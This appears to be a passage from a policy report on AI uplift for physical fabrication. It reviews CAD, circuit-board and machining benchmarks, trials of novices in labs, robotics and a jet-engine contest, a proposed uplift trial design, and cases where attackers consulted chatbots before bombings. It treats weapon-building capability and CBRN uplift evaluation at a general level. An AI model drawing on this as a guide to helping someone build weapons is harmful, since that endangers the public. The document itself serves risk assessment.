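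Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RealCADBench*, often gave the models less information. Their tasks came from 19 categories of factory equipment, and the input was a description, a drawing, a product photograph or a computer-generated picture. They reported results on 1,770 tasks. On single parts, GPT-5.5's programs ran and produced a valid object 93% of the time, the highest rate among the nine models tested. But the surfaces of those objects scored only 0.14 for overlap with the reference, on a scale from 0 to 1.

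Overlap here means the space both objects occupy divided by the total space they cover. Two identical boxes that overlap by half score one third, because they share half a box and together cover one and a half. The surface version compares only a thin outer layer on a fairly coarse grid, so a wall misplaced by about 1% of the part's length may score zero. A score of 0.14 therefore doesn't mean that 86% of the part was wrong. GPT-5.5's overlap by volume was higher, at 0.38, but still poor.

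Software rescales each object to match the reference before comparing them, so a bracket with perfect proportions but half the right size could get full marks even though it wouldn't fit. The averages also leave out objects that could not be scored. Kimi K3 had the highest overlap by volume, 0.45, but its programs ran only 34% of the time. If failures counted as zero, its average would fall to about 0.15 and GPT-5.5's to about 0.36.

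Objects made of several parts were harder still, with an average overlap by volume of 0.23, compared with 0.41 for single parts in photographs. But an AI judge that looked at pictures of the results gave the assemblies 65 out of 100 and the single parts 62. The tasks in the two groups were not matched, but this suggests that an assembly can look about right when its parts are in the wrong places.

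### Parts that have to bear a load

In May 2026, Son, Park and colleagues in South Korea tested strength as well as shape in *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*. They used software that divides a digital part into many small pieces and calculates how they stretch and bend under load. They collected 50 design briefs, 20 for single parts and 30 for assemblies, from patents, suppliers' datasheets, engineering standards and competitions. One brief was for a single-seat off-road vehicle's frame, which had to survive a rollover without buckling.

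Two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, made 400 first attempts, and none of the attempts passed every check. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best average on single parts, meeting 32.7% of requirements, and GPT-5.5 had the best on assemblies, at 15%.

None of the 400 attempts passed, but a pass meant meeting every requirement in the brief. A model that meets each of six independent requirements 32.7% of the time will meet all six only about once in 800 attempts. The averages show that the models got a fair amount right, though a frame that meets a third of its requirements is still useless.

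After the models received one report on what had failed, their revised designs met 13.4 percentage points more of the requirements on average, and one of the 400 passed every check. Son and colleagues then gave GPT-5.5 up to ten attempts at each brief, with a planning step, pictures of the part from 21 angles and increasingly detailed reports. It met 60.5% of requirements, up from 38.8% in a shorter run with two attempts, and nine of the 50 designs passed every check. Each brief took an average of 68 minutes.

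Some of the nine successes came from real engineering. For example, GPT-5.5 turned a steel column that was too slender into a braced box, which passed. In three other cases the physics was mostly right, and the model only had to supply labels or data that the checking software needed. Some of the 400 first attempts probably also failed because they lacked such labels or data, so the original result may understate how good the designs were. The models are also older than the leaders in *Parametric CAD Bench v3*, and newer ones would probably do better on the same briefs.

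### Mechanisms that have to move

*Can It Actually Work?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems design moving mechanisms. Its benchmark, FunCADBench, covers 46 families of mechanism, including clamps, gear transmissions, mechanical counters and alarm clocks. Each task describes what the device should do, and the AI system chooses the mechanism. A design succeeds only if it does the whole job in a physics simulation. A clamp, for example, has to close, hold an object and release it.

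Four models each had one attempt of up to three hours at each of 46 tasks. Between them they solved 34. Fable 5.1 solved the most, but only five of the 15 most complex tasks. All four did worst on tasks that depended heavily on contact between parts, such as catching, sliding and letting go.

The researchers also varied how much help GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 received:

| Help given to the model | Tasks solved by Astra | Tasks solved by Grok |
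| --- | --- | --- |
| List of requirements | 1 of 46 | 3 of 46 |
| Requirements and a simulator | 8 of 46 | 10 of 46 |
| Full set of tests, with only pass or fail reported | 0 of 46 | 8 of 46 |
| Full set of tests, with details of each failure | 22 of 46 | 19 of 46 |
| The same, but the designing model sees no images | 20 of 46 | 18 of 46 |

Astra's score of zero overstates the effect of removing the details, because in that condition it submitted some work before finishing. The same models still did far better when they were given the exact errors. Seeing the part helped them little, and they seem to have relied mainly on code and measurements.

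A simulator alone helped less because the models did not always test the right things. Astra tested a clock's timekeeping and its striker separately but never ran the full sequence of setting, sounding and stopping the alarm. In the finished design, the hour wheel collided with the alarm lever. With the full set of tests, Fable 5.1 caught a similar problem in a gripper. The gripper could grasp an object once, but the object tipped over on release and the second grasp missed. After Fable widened the contact pads and the support and lowered the maximum input force, both grasps worked.

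The researchers specified in advance what the tests for the benchmark tasks must cover. Other requests need new tests. In Zhang and colleagues' system, one AI agent proposes these and another reviews them, as the team did for a machine that brings a cup within reach. This method could help a user who doesn't know what to test, but such a user is unlikely to notice if both agents miss something.

The simulator also treats the parts as rigid, so a design could pass with a lever too thin to survive use. The South Korean study tested for this kind of weakness, but mostly in structures that don't have to move. A working machine has to move correctly and be strong enough for use. Zhang and colleagues printed and assembled several prototypes, including a two-digit counter and a gravity-powered timer, and filmed them operating. The prototypes show that some designs work outside a computer, but the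 team did not report how often. Small errors in printing or assembly can make a mechanism jam even if it ran smoothly in simulation.

### Why the scores disagree

A reader could use these tests to argue either that AI designs parts well or that it can barely design them. The table compares the main results.

| Study | What the AI system receives | What it has to achieve | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
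| Chen and colleagues | A description or a drawing with dimensions | An editable model that matches the reference | Average score of 61% for Opus 5.5, and 85% on drawings |
| Li and colleagues | A description, drawing, photograph or computer-generated picture | A valid object that matches the reference | 93% of GPT-5.5's programs ran, but surface overlap was 0.14 |
| Son and colleagues | An engineering brief with numerical limits | A design that passes checks of shape and strength | Best first attempts on single parts met 32.7% of requirements, with no full passes |
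| Zhang and colleagues | A request for a mechanism | A mechanism that does the whole job in simulation | 22 of 46 tasks for Astra with detailed feedback |

The results differ partly because the researchers supplied different amounts of the design. A drawing with dimensions specifies nearly everything, while a photograph doesn't show the back of the part, and a request for a clock leaves the system to design the whole mechanism. The results also differ because only some systems could test their work before submitting it. Most of the models in *RealCADBench* wrote a program without running it, whereas the agents in the other three studies could run their programs and correct mistakes.

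The gap between 85% and 32.7% reflects some progress as well as easier tasks, because the leading models in *Parametric CAD Bench v3* were newer than any in the May study.

The closest guide to whether a part will work is the share of designs that pass every relevant test, as in the last two studies. A part that is 85% right may need only a small correction, or it may have a hole in the wrong place and not fit.

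### Plans for a machine shop

*Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (Karvonen, April 2025) tested whether leading AI models could plan how to make one simple brass part on a mill and a lathe. Karvonen, an AI researcher who had worked in machine shops, considered this a routine job for most machinists, but every model failed. Most could not even describe the part correctly from the pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the main features in about one attempt in four, but its plans were still unworkable. It usually proposed clamping the part by the end that needed drilling, where the clamp would block the drill.

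Karvonen attributed this to a lack of written examples, because much of what machinists know is tacit and they seldom record why they set up a job a particular way. That may well be part of the explanation. Newer models have improved greatly at reading drawings, however, so the test is now a historical baseline.

A later test found some progress in planning too. In *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, Andy, a mechanical engineer and co-founder of Amodo, gave AI models drawings of two lathe parts and scored each machining plan against 30 to 50 pass-or-fail checks. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, always chose a suitable piece of metal, even when some options were slightly too short. They usually put the operations in the right order and aimed for the middle of the permitted size range.

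However, no model produced a fully working plan for the harder part. Their plans sometimes mixed up two diameters, left the free end of the metal unsupported, or omitted the step of resetting the machine's position reading after a cut. Prompting the models to review their work did not improve their scores.

Such mistakes matter because each cut depends on the ones before it. If the machinist doesn't reset the position reading, every later length is wrong, even if the plan gives the right numbers. If the metal lacks support, it bends away from the tool and the later diameters are wrong. A plan can therefore pass 38 of 40 checks, a score of 95%, and still ruin the part.

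The same arithmetic makes flawless plans rare. If a model passes each of 40 independent checks 95% of the time, it will pass all of them only about 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13). At 99% per check, the figure rises to about 67%. A fairly small improvement in reliability on each check could therefore be enough for a model that usually fails to start producing flawless plans most of the time.

Real errors are not independent, and some are harmless. For example, a plan may choose a slower way to hold the metal and still produce a good part. Other errors make several checks fail at once, so Andy expects scores to jump when models learn to avoid them consistently. Opus 4.6 is older than the Opus models in the CAD studies, so this jump may already have happened.

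An experienced machinist would spot many of these errors before starting the machine, but a beginner might not, so weak planning is a barrier mainly for beginners who want to make metal parts. It matters much less for printed plastic, because slicing software plans the printer's movements.

### Circuit boards

A circuit board holds electronic components and the copper tracks that connect them. The designer chooses the components, draws a diagram of the connections and then lays out the board. AI systems seem to have improved faster at this than at mechanical design. In 2024, an article about language models on the electronics site Hackaday concluded that people might as well do the whole job by hand. Two years later, *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?* (Posch, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 69.3%, plus or minus 10 percentage points, on EEBench, a test of AI agents on electrical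 engineering tasks. Claude Opus 5 did about as well, but was slower and cost more.

As with mechanical parts, a circuit board that looks right may not work. *EDA Bench* tests AI agents on 35 tasks based on openly published hardware. It is meant to catch boards that are valid files and look plausible but don't do their intended electrical job. AI has also been weak at routing, the step of laying out the copper tracks. In July 2026, *PCBWorld* (Song, Park and colleagues) reported that AI methods that learn to route boards still lagged behind conventional software that follows fixed rules. This may not hold back a chatbot agent much if it can run the conventional software.

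The best evidence of working hardware comes from Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026), which describes a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet that Claude designed. All three prototypes worked without fixes to their circuits. A little over a year earlier, Anthropic's models could not reliably lay out a board. OpenAI's *Accelerating engineering for the physical world*, also from November 2026, says its models are helping the company's hardware teams test ideas faster, and includes a device designed with Astra. Each company chose what to showcase, so these examples show what the models can do but not how often they fail.

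AI may be well suited to designing electronics because designers mostly combine standard components with published specifications, and software can check many of the design rules. Specialist factories can make the circuit board to order, so the customer needs little manual skill. But AI board design adds little for an armed group or a hobbyist building an ordinary drone, because flight controllers can already be bought. It would be more useful for an unusual device with no commercial equivalent.

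### How fast AI design is improving

Because the tasks and scoring keep changing between tests, comparing successive models on the same tasks is more informative than drawing a single trend line through all the results. In Chen and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra scored 56.9%, compared with 30.0% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in the same agent software. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 10 points more than Opus 5, but roughly 87% of that gain came from tasks involving drawings, and its score for building from a description barely changed.

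Progress is therefore fast but uneven. Astra's attempts at the 100 tasks cost about $318 in total, or roughly $3 each, and took 14 minutes on average. At that price a user can generate many drafts, and better simulation could filter out more of the bad ones before anyone makes a part. Policymakers would be unwise to assume that AI will remain poor at original mechanical design.

Making the part could still be difficult. In *Superhuman Hardware Design Is The Easy Part*, published by the investment firm a16z, Keil (2026) expects hardware design to keep improving but argues that information gets lost between the digital and physical worlds. Keil's first drone took eight months, caught fire after the first assembly and hit a neighbour's roof after the second. A better design would probably not have prevented both accidents, though good advice might have.

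### Copying a tested file or designing a new part

Someone who wants an ordinary bracket can download a design that other people have already printed, broken and improved. An AI system can draw a new one in minutes, but nobody will have tested it. Suppose, for illustration, that one AI draft in five works and the published file nearly always does. Someone relying on AI would have to make and test five brackets on average to get one that works. Even if four AI drafts in five worked, the published file would still be the safer choice.

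Testing a new weapon design is more dangerous than testing a bracket, because a weapon that fails can injure the person testing it. This gives beginners more reason to copy an existing design, so AI design is unlikely to add much for those who want a common type of printed gun or drone fitting.

People can sometimes adapt an existing design instead of copying it exactly or starting from nothing, but shared 3D files are often meshes, which are awkward to alter. *CADMAGEDDON* (Pavlov, Gavrilov and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that turns a mesh of a single part into an editable CAD model. Software measures the mesh, and a language model selects shapes and operations to reproduce it. The agent outperformed earlier methods on five benchmarks. It uses an open-weight model and can run on a single graphics card or a recent laptop.

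Pavlov and colleagues were addressing a legitimate need, since companies often don't want to upload their own parts to an outside service. But when the agent runs locally, no AI company can monitor what people ask it to do. Tools like this one make it easier to adapt an existing design, which for most people is probably a more realistic use of AI than inventing a mechanism. However, tests of the original design don't fully apply to the adapted one. Moving a hole in a bracket can weaken it, for example, so someone has to test the new version.

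AI design will probably most help people who already know how to test parts and need something that nobody has published. They could be hobbyists who publish designs for others, or armed groups with a workshop and an unusual problem. They can judge a draft, describe what went wrong and try again. In the mechanism tests, Astra's score rose from 8 tasks with only a simulator to 22 with a full set of tests and detailed feedback.

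## Does AI help inexperienced people finish physical work?

A good design is little use to a beginner who can't build a working object from it. Controlled trials, in which researchers randomly decide who gets AI, are the best way to test whether chatbots help beginners do this. No public trial appears to have measured whether AI helps people make conventional weapons or harmless stand-ins for them.

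The closest research on weapons concerns plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote such plans, some with an unreleased AI model and some with only a search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI, and their grades showed a material improvement only in the radiological ones. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the study can't show whether the participants could have made anything.

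Evidence about finishing physical work therefore has to come from other fields. The most useful examples are a contest to build a jet engine, an experiment with robot dogs and an eight-week laboratory trial.

### A jet engine in four weeks

In spring 2026 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held the JARVIS Challenge, in which undergraduates had four weeks to design, build and test a small jet engine, relying mainly on AI for engineering help. According to MIT AeroAstro's *Can AI build a jet engine?*, the 31 students, many of whom had never seen the inside of a gas turbine, formed seven teams. They had almost unlimited use of leading models, including Claude and ChatGPT, though the university's account omits the versions.

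One team withdrew by the end of the first week, and only two tested complete engines. The winners, 811 Crew, resisted using AI throughout the contest. Their engine started, ran on jet fuel and generated net thrust. The other team, Fast and Fractured, had no experience with gas turbines and used AI heavily to compare designs. It was the only one of the three finalists whose small test combustor lit on the first attempt, but in the full test its engine's rotor rubbed against the housing and seized.

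This is weak evidence against AI, because the winners also knew more about engines at the start. Some had taken courses on gas turbine design, and others had experience building things. Zachary Cordero, one of the professors who ran the contest, said that performance correlated strongly with year in school, while younger students used AI more often. If experience helps a team win and also makes it less likely to use a chatbot, light users of AI will tend to win even if AI helps everyone. Andreea Bobu, another of the professors, thought the winners' scepticism had slowed them down.

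Every team had access to AI, so the contest can't show how many engines the same students would have built without it. The organisers believe AI greatly speeds up this kind of engineering, and they may be right.

In the first week, the students used AI to summarise textbooks, learn design software and compare options. They found it less useful once they had to produce detailed designs and order parts, because the chatbots' false statements and tendency to agree with the user slowed them down. Later they depended on outside manufacturers. AI searches found suppliers who had no interest in the tight schedule, and the ones who delivered had personal relationships with the team. Zolti Spakovszky, who directs MIT's Gas Turbine Laboratory, concluded that manufacturing remained "the fundamental rate-limiting step".

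Manufacturing held the students back even though they had machine shops, commercial software, professional suppliers and weekly reviews by faculty. Someone working alone at home has none of these. But a jet engine is much harder to make than most things people print, and four weeks is very little time. The result is more relevant to someone who wants to make difficult metal parts than to someone who copies a plastic part.

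### Programming a robot dog

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a small experiment on a different kind of physical task, getting an unfamiliar machine to work. In August 2025, the company randomly split eight employees who weren't robotics experts into two teams and gave each team a day to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude, whose best version at the time was Opus 4.1, and the other had only the internet.

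On the four programming tasks that both teams completed, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the team without it took 361. Claude helped most with connecting a computer to the robot and its sensors. There were several ways to do this, and the team without Claude discarded the easiest one because it believed a false claim online. Beginners in many hobbies also find too many instructions and have no good way to choose between them.

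The experiment compared only two teams, so a single skilled or unlucky member could account for much of the gap. The organisers eventually gave the team without Claude a hint, which narrowed the gap. But all the participants normally used Claude every day, so the team that lost it was probably slower than people who had never relied on it. The team without Claude still wrote its control program faster once it had a connection, though the other team's program was easier to use.

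In June, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) reported in *Project Fetch* that they had repeated the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. The model completed the four shared tasks in an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds over three trials. Less than a year earlier, people using AI had taken three hours. A researcher plugged in the laptop and approved the model's commands but did none of the programming.

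Neither the human teams nor Opus 4.7 got the robot to fetch the ball on its own. Opus 4.7 could move the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the start, but couldn't control it well enough to bring it back. After some practice, people could bring the ball back with a handheld controller, because they could see it drifting and correct for it. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball. Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably do the same with more time and better supporting tools.

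The experiment used a factory-built robot, so it involved no fabrication. Its results are most relevant to setting up machines and programming drones, where AI models have also made quick progress on Drone-Bench. They are much weaker evidence of whether a beginner can fit parts together.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The best evidence on hands-on skill comes from biology. In summer 2025 Active Site, a non-profit, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions to complete a series of practical tasks. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The second group could choose among the leading models of the time, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. The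 models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so filtering can't explain the result.

The novices received goals but no instructions. They had to find a method, pick the right materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well about 76% of the time.

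Most forecasters expected AI to help much more than it did. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known. The median forecasts were that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it. The virologists, who knew the work best, were the furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a good record of predicting events in general, were closest, with 8% and 16%. Specialists can evidently misjudge what beginners will manage, which is a reason to be careful with expert opinion about novices using chatbots and printers until someone tests it.

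### What the laboratory result rules out

With only nine successes in total, the trial left a lot of uncertainty. The difference between the groups was 5.2% − 6.6%, or −1.4 percentage points. A standard approximation gives its margin of error:

1.96 × √(0.052 × 0.948 ÷ 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 76) ≈ 7.5 percentage points

The 95% range for the effect of AI therefore runs from about −9 to +6 percentage points. This approximation is rough with so few successes, and a method better suited to small counts gives about −10 to +7. At the top of the first range, AI would raise the success rate from 6.6% to nearly 13%. The trial can't rule out that AI almost doubled a novice's chance of finishing, or that it cut that chance by more than half.

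The range is even wider in relative terms. Hong and colleagues estimate that people with AI were 0.79 times as likely to finish as people without it, with a range from 0.24 to 2.62. The forecasters had expected AI to raise the success rate from about 12% to 27%. That 15-point gain is well outside the plausible range for the absolute difference, but it is a 2.25-fold increase, which is inside the relative range. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI in mid-2025 did not turn large numbers of novices into competent laboratory workers, but it is too imprecise to show whether AI doubled a small chance of success.

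The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, far higher than those they observed. At the observed rate, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The results for single tasks and steps look better for AI. On one core task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% and 62.5% succeeded (P = 0.025). The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the later tasks, 21 were reached by more of the AI group than the internet group. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished,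 so it deserves less weight than the main result.

AI could help modestly at each step without visibly increasing the number of people who finish, because few people finished. The chain-of-steps model gives the same result when some steps are very hard.

In the internet group, 55.3% taught themselves the task without a mentor or AI. Experts had thought it would be hard for beginners because people usually learn it from a mentor. This result counts against the view that tacit knowledge blocks most beginners from any one skill, although they found combining several skills much harder.

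### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

A later study of the AI group's chats and notebooks suggests it is only partly true that the AI gave good advice and the novices could not carry it out. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked at a task that began with a puzzle people could solve on a computer. Participants had to choose the right components from a set and the right method for joining them. A chatbot ought to be good at this sort of problem.

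Of the 60 people who ordered components, only 29 used the right components and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41%) completed the task. The original analysis counted 56 people as having chosen the right components. The 12 who succeeded were only 21% of that group, which made it look as if most had failed at the physical work. But many of the 56 had ordered a mixture of right and wrong components and then used the wrong ones.

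Of the 29 people who made the right choice despite bad advice, 12 (41%) completed the task. If better advice had led all 60 people to make that choice, and they had succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This is probably too optimistic, since the 29 may also have been more careful workers. Better advice on this step would not have helped the 17 who made the right choice and still failed.

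Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. AI may therefore be able to help more than the trial's headline result suggests.

The participants' behaviour also limited what they got from AI. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph may be the easiest way for a beginner to report a problem. People who used AI more did not do better on the one task where the researchers could check this. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. Between the second week and the last, the AI group came to think AI helped less, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

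### Work on a screen, and newer models

AI has produced much larger gains for beginners when the whole task is on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding problems from about 5% to over 17%. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (2026), Brosch, Langer and colleagues gave AI to some of 673 German IT apprentices, chosen at random. AI raised their performance by 26 to 31 percentage points on tasks beyond their training.

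Professional researchers seem to experience a similar contrast. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

Trials can also go out of date quickly. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial with 157 participants that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The people with AI did not do significantly better, and hardly anyone solved the harder problems. By June, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the AI agents of April 2026 made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise.

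Physical work is unlikely to change as abruptly as computing work. An agent can take over a whole computing task, so the user's skill no longer matters much. In a workshop, an agent can do the planning and programming, but a person still has to do the fitting. The part of the Active Site result that depended on faulty advice is probably already out of date, but the part that depended on manual skill may hold for longer.

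Forecasters who had seen the trial's results expected little change. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would finish if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. If faulty advice mattered as much as the study of the transcripts suggests, the 7% forecast could be too low. Nobody appears to have published such a repeat yet.

### What carries over to fabrication

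None of these experiments involved a beginner at home with a printer and a downloaded file, but each resembles that situation in some way.

| Evidence | What it shares with home fabrication | Main differences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JARVIS | People had to make real parts and fit them together | A much harder object, with workshops, suppliers and faculty |
| Project Fetch | Beginners had to get an unfamiliar machine working | A finished robot, with nothing to make |
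| Active Site | Novices taught themselves manual skills over several weeks | Biology, with the equipment and materials provided |

Someone who copies a popular printed design has an easier job than the Active Site volunteers, because other people have already chosen the parts and the method, and a bad print is often visible within hours. The closest comparison is probably the single laboratory task that more than half of the internet group completed. If so, many beginners can succeed without AI, and AI would most likely help them succeed sooner and with fewer failed attempts. It may also help a few people finish who would otherwise have given up.

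A person making metal parts is more like the MIT students. Design advice would help, but the machine work would still take most of the time.

For a device with no published design, the choice of components and method matters most. Mid-2025 models often got this choice wrong in the laboratory, but newer models do better, and CAD scores have also risen. The old trials therefore probably underestimate current AI most for devices of this kind. The builder still has to test the result.

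All three experiments leave out some of what makes a weapon hard to build. Active Site supplied the materials, so nobody had to buy a restricted component or worry about attracting attention. The MIT students had trouble with suppliers even though their project was legal and backed by a famous university.

The experiments also provide little evidence about who gives up. Active Site paid its volunteers by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and 84% of them attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. People working for themselves can quit whenever they like. If AI mainly helps by keeping discouraged beginners going, as Klempner argues, most of the effect will not show up in a trial that pays people to keep going.

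### A fair trial with a harmless object

Researchers could fill many of these gaps without involving weapons. They could ask beginners to make a small hand-cranked desk fan from printed parts and ordinary hardware, first by copying a published design and then by altering it to fit an unusual stand for which no design exists. This would test separately whether AI helps with copying and with making something new. Commercial chatbots have no reason to refuse either request, so the trial would measure what AI can contribute when safeguards don't interfere.

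The novices would need three groups:

- One would have the internet, including hobby forums, throughout the trial.
- Another would have the same resources and AI from the first day.
- A third would start with the internet alone and get AI halfway through.

The fan trial includes the third group because many people will turn to a chatbot only when they are stuck. Gupta and colleagues similarly had some people write a plan without AI and revise it with AI the next day. But their internet-only group did not come back on the second day, so some of the improvement may have come from having more time. In the fan trial, the internet group would keep working until the end, which would separate the benefit of AI from that of persistence.

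Participants in the fan trial should be free to ask questions on the forums, as hobbyists normally can. Active Site let its internet group read forums but not post, to stop participants from getting outside help. A similar rule in the fan trial would tend to make AI's uplift look larger than it is.

If the internet group can ask questions on forums, a forum member may paste in a chatbot's answer. It is also hard to stop the group from using AI directly. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of uplift trials. One expected cheating to be a much bigger problem than in drug trials, where the control group usually can't get the drug. The paper's suggestions include restricted laptops, separate schedules for the groups, and an amnesty at the end in which participants can admit to breaking the rules. Active Site blocked AI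 tools, including the summaries in search results, and only four of its 76 internet users reported using AI anyway.

Models can change during a trial too. Active Site's participants got GPT-5 after six weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week, so people who worked faster had less help from the newest models. The fan trial could avoid this by fixing the model versions at the start, if the developers agreed to keep them available. The researchers should also give everyone some training in using AI before assigning the groups, because otherwise the trial may mostly measure who already knows how to ask a chatbot for help.

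The main outcome should be a working fan, such as one that runs for ten minutes without jamming. The person judging it should not know which group made it. Researchers should also record each step, the number of attempts, the hours of work and the point where people quit, because Active Site's step-by-step records showed progress that its main measure missed. Participants should buy the hardware themselves from a fixed budget and receive the same payment whether or not they finish.

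The number of participants depends on how often people succeed without AI. If that share is p₁ and the share with AI is p₂, the number needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed in each group |
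| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 45% | 160 |
| 50% | 60% | 385 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 318 |
| 6.6% | 7.9% | About 6,100 |

The second row uses the success rates from the imaginary bicycle trial, in which a chatbot made success 1.2 times as likely. The last row applies the same relative gain to Active Site's success rate, which would require a trial so large that no one is likely to pay for it. Researchers should therefore run a pilot and adjust the task until between a third and a half of novices can do it unaided. A trial of 480 novices, with 160 in each of the three groups, could then detect a rise from 30% to 45%, but would probably miss a smaller one.

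The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, according to an essay published by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and written by one of the people who ran the trial. The essay calls the need for skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, because the trial took four people more than a year of full-time work. It proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster benchmark tests that developers can run on each new model. A fan trial might cost less per person because it would not need a specialised laboratory.

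The trial should also include experienced makers, again with a random half using AI. Almost all of them could probably copy the published fan, so the researchers should measure how long they take to produce a good altered version. About 63 people in each group would be enough to detect a reduction of half a standard deviation in completion time. Skilled people can recognise bad advice, which many of the laboratory novices could not, and can pass on any gain to beginners by publishing better designs.

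## What attackers have asked AI for, and what AI safeguards cover

Trials measure how much AI helps volunteers with harmless tasks. Police statements and court records are more direct evidence about people who meant to hurt someone, but they rarely show whether AI made a difference. To judge a case, we need to know what help the person wanted from AI, whether that help was easy to find elsewhere, whether anyone built a device, and whether there is evidence that AI changed the outcome.

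### Two explosions and a gun mount

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Green Beret, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The truck, which he had loaded with fireworks and fuel, then blew up. MPR News' *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning* (2025) reports that he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* adds that he looked into how much explosive he would need, where to buy fireworks and how to buy a phone without identifying himself.

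The local sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called this use of AI a "game-changer" and said it was the first US case he knew of in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a device. But most of the questions police described were about shopping, quantities and the law, and a search engine could probably have answered them. Livelsberger also had military training that most people lack. The explosion slightly injured seven people and did almost no damage to the hotel. Officials weren't sure what had set it off but thought it might have been the flash from his gun, so it is hard to attribute much of the result to ChatGPT. Experts quoted in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) disagreed about whether ChatGPT's role was a reason for concern.

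The bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025 was much more destructive. It killed the bomber, Guy Edward Bartkus, injured others and destroyed the clinic. According to the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, Bartkus used an AI chat application that January to look into producing powerful explosions.

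Three days after that research, Daniel Park arrived to stay with Bartkus for two weeks. Prosecutors alleged that Park shared Bartkus's extremist views, had shipped him large amounts of an explosive ingredient, and joined him in "running experiments" in a garage. Park died in custody in June 2025 after his arrest, the Seattle television station KIRO 7 reported, so no court tested these allegations. If they are true, Bartkus had materials and a human partner as well as a chatbot. Klempner's argument about isolated attackers requires that AI can replace an accomplice, and this case therefore can't show whether it can.

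The gun mount was a hobbyist's project, and nobody used it in an attack. In January 2025 a widely shared video showed an engineer who calls himself STS 3D giving spoken orders to a motorised rifle, which aimed and fired at nearby walls. The device used an OpenAI service to interpret his speech, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret*. He had built the machinery himself, and other speech-recognition software was easy to get, so AI mainly made the device more convenient to control. OpenAI said it had "proactively identified" the violation and told the developer to stop, according to Tangermann's *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle*. A company can detect and stop misuse in this way only while the model runs on its own computers.

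### Later attacks, and an AI-designed gun

In June 2025, police in New York arrested a man for throwing an improvised explosive device onto subway tracks. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, reports that he claimed to have "used AI" to help make it. The previous month, a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, stabbed classmates at his school after using AI to draft a manifesto and prepare the attack. He used a knife, so he didn't need help making a weapon. GNET concludes that AI's effect in cases like these is difficult to determine.

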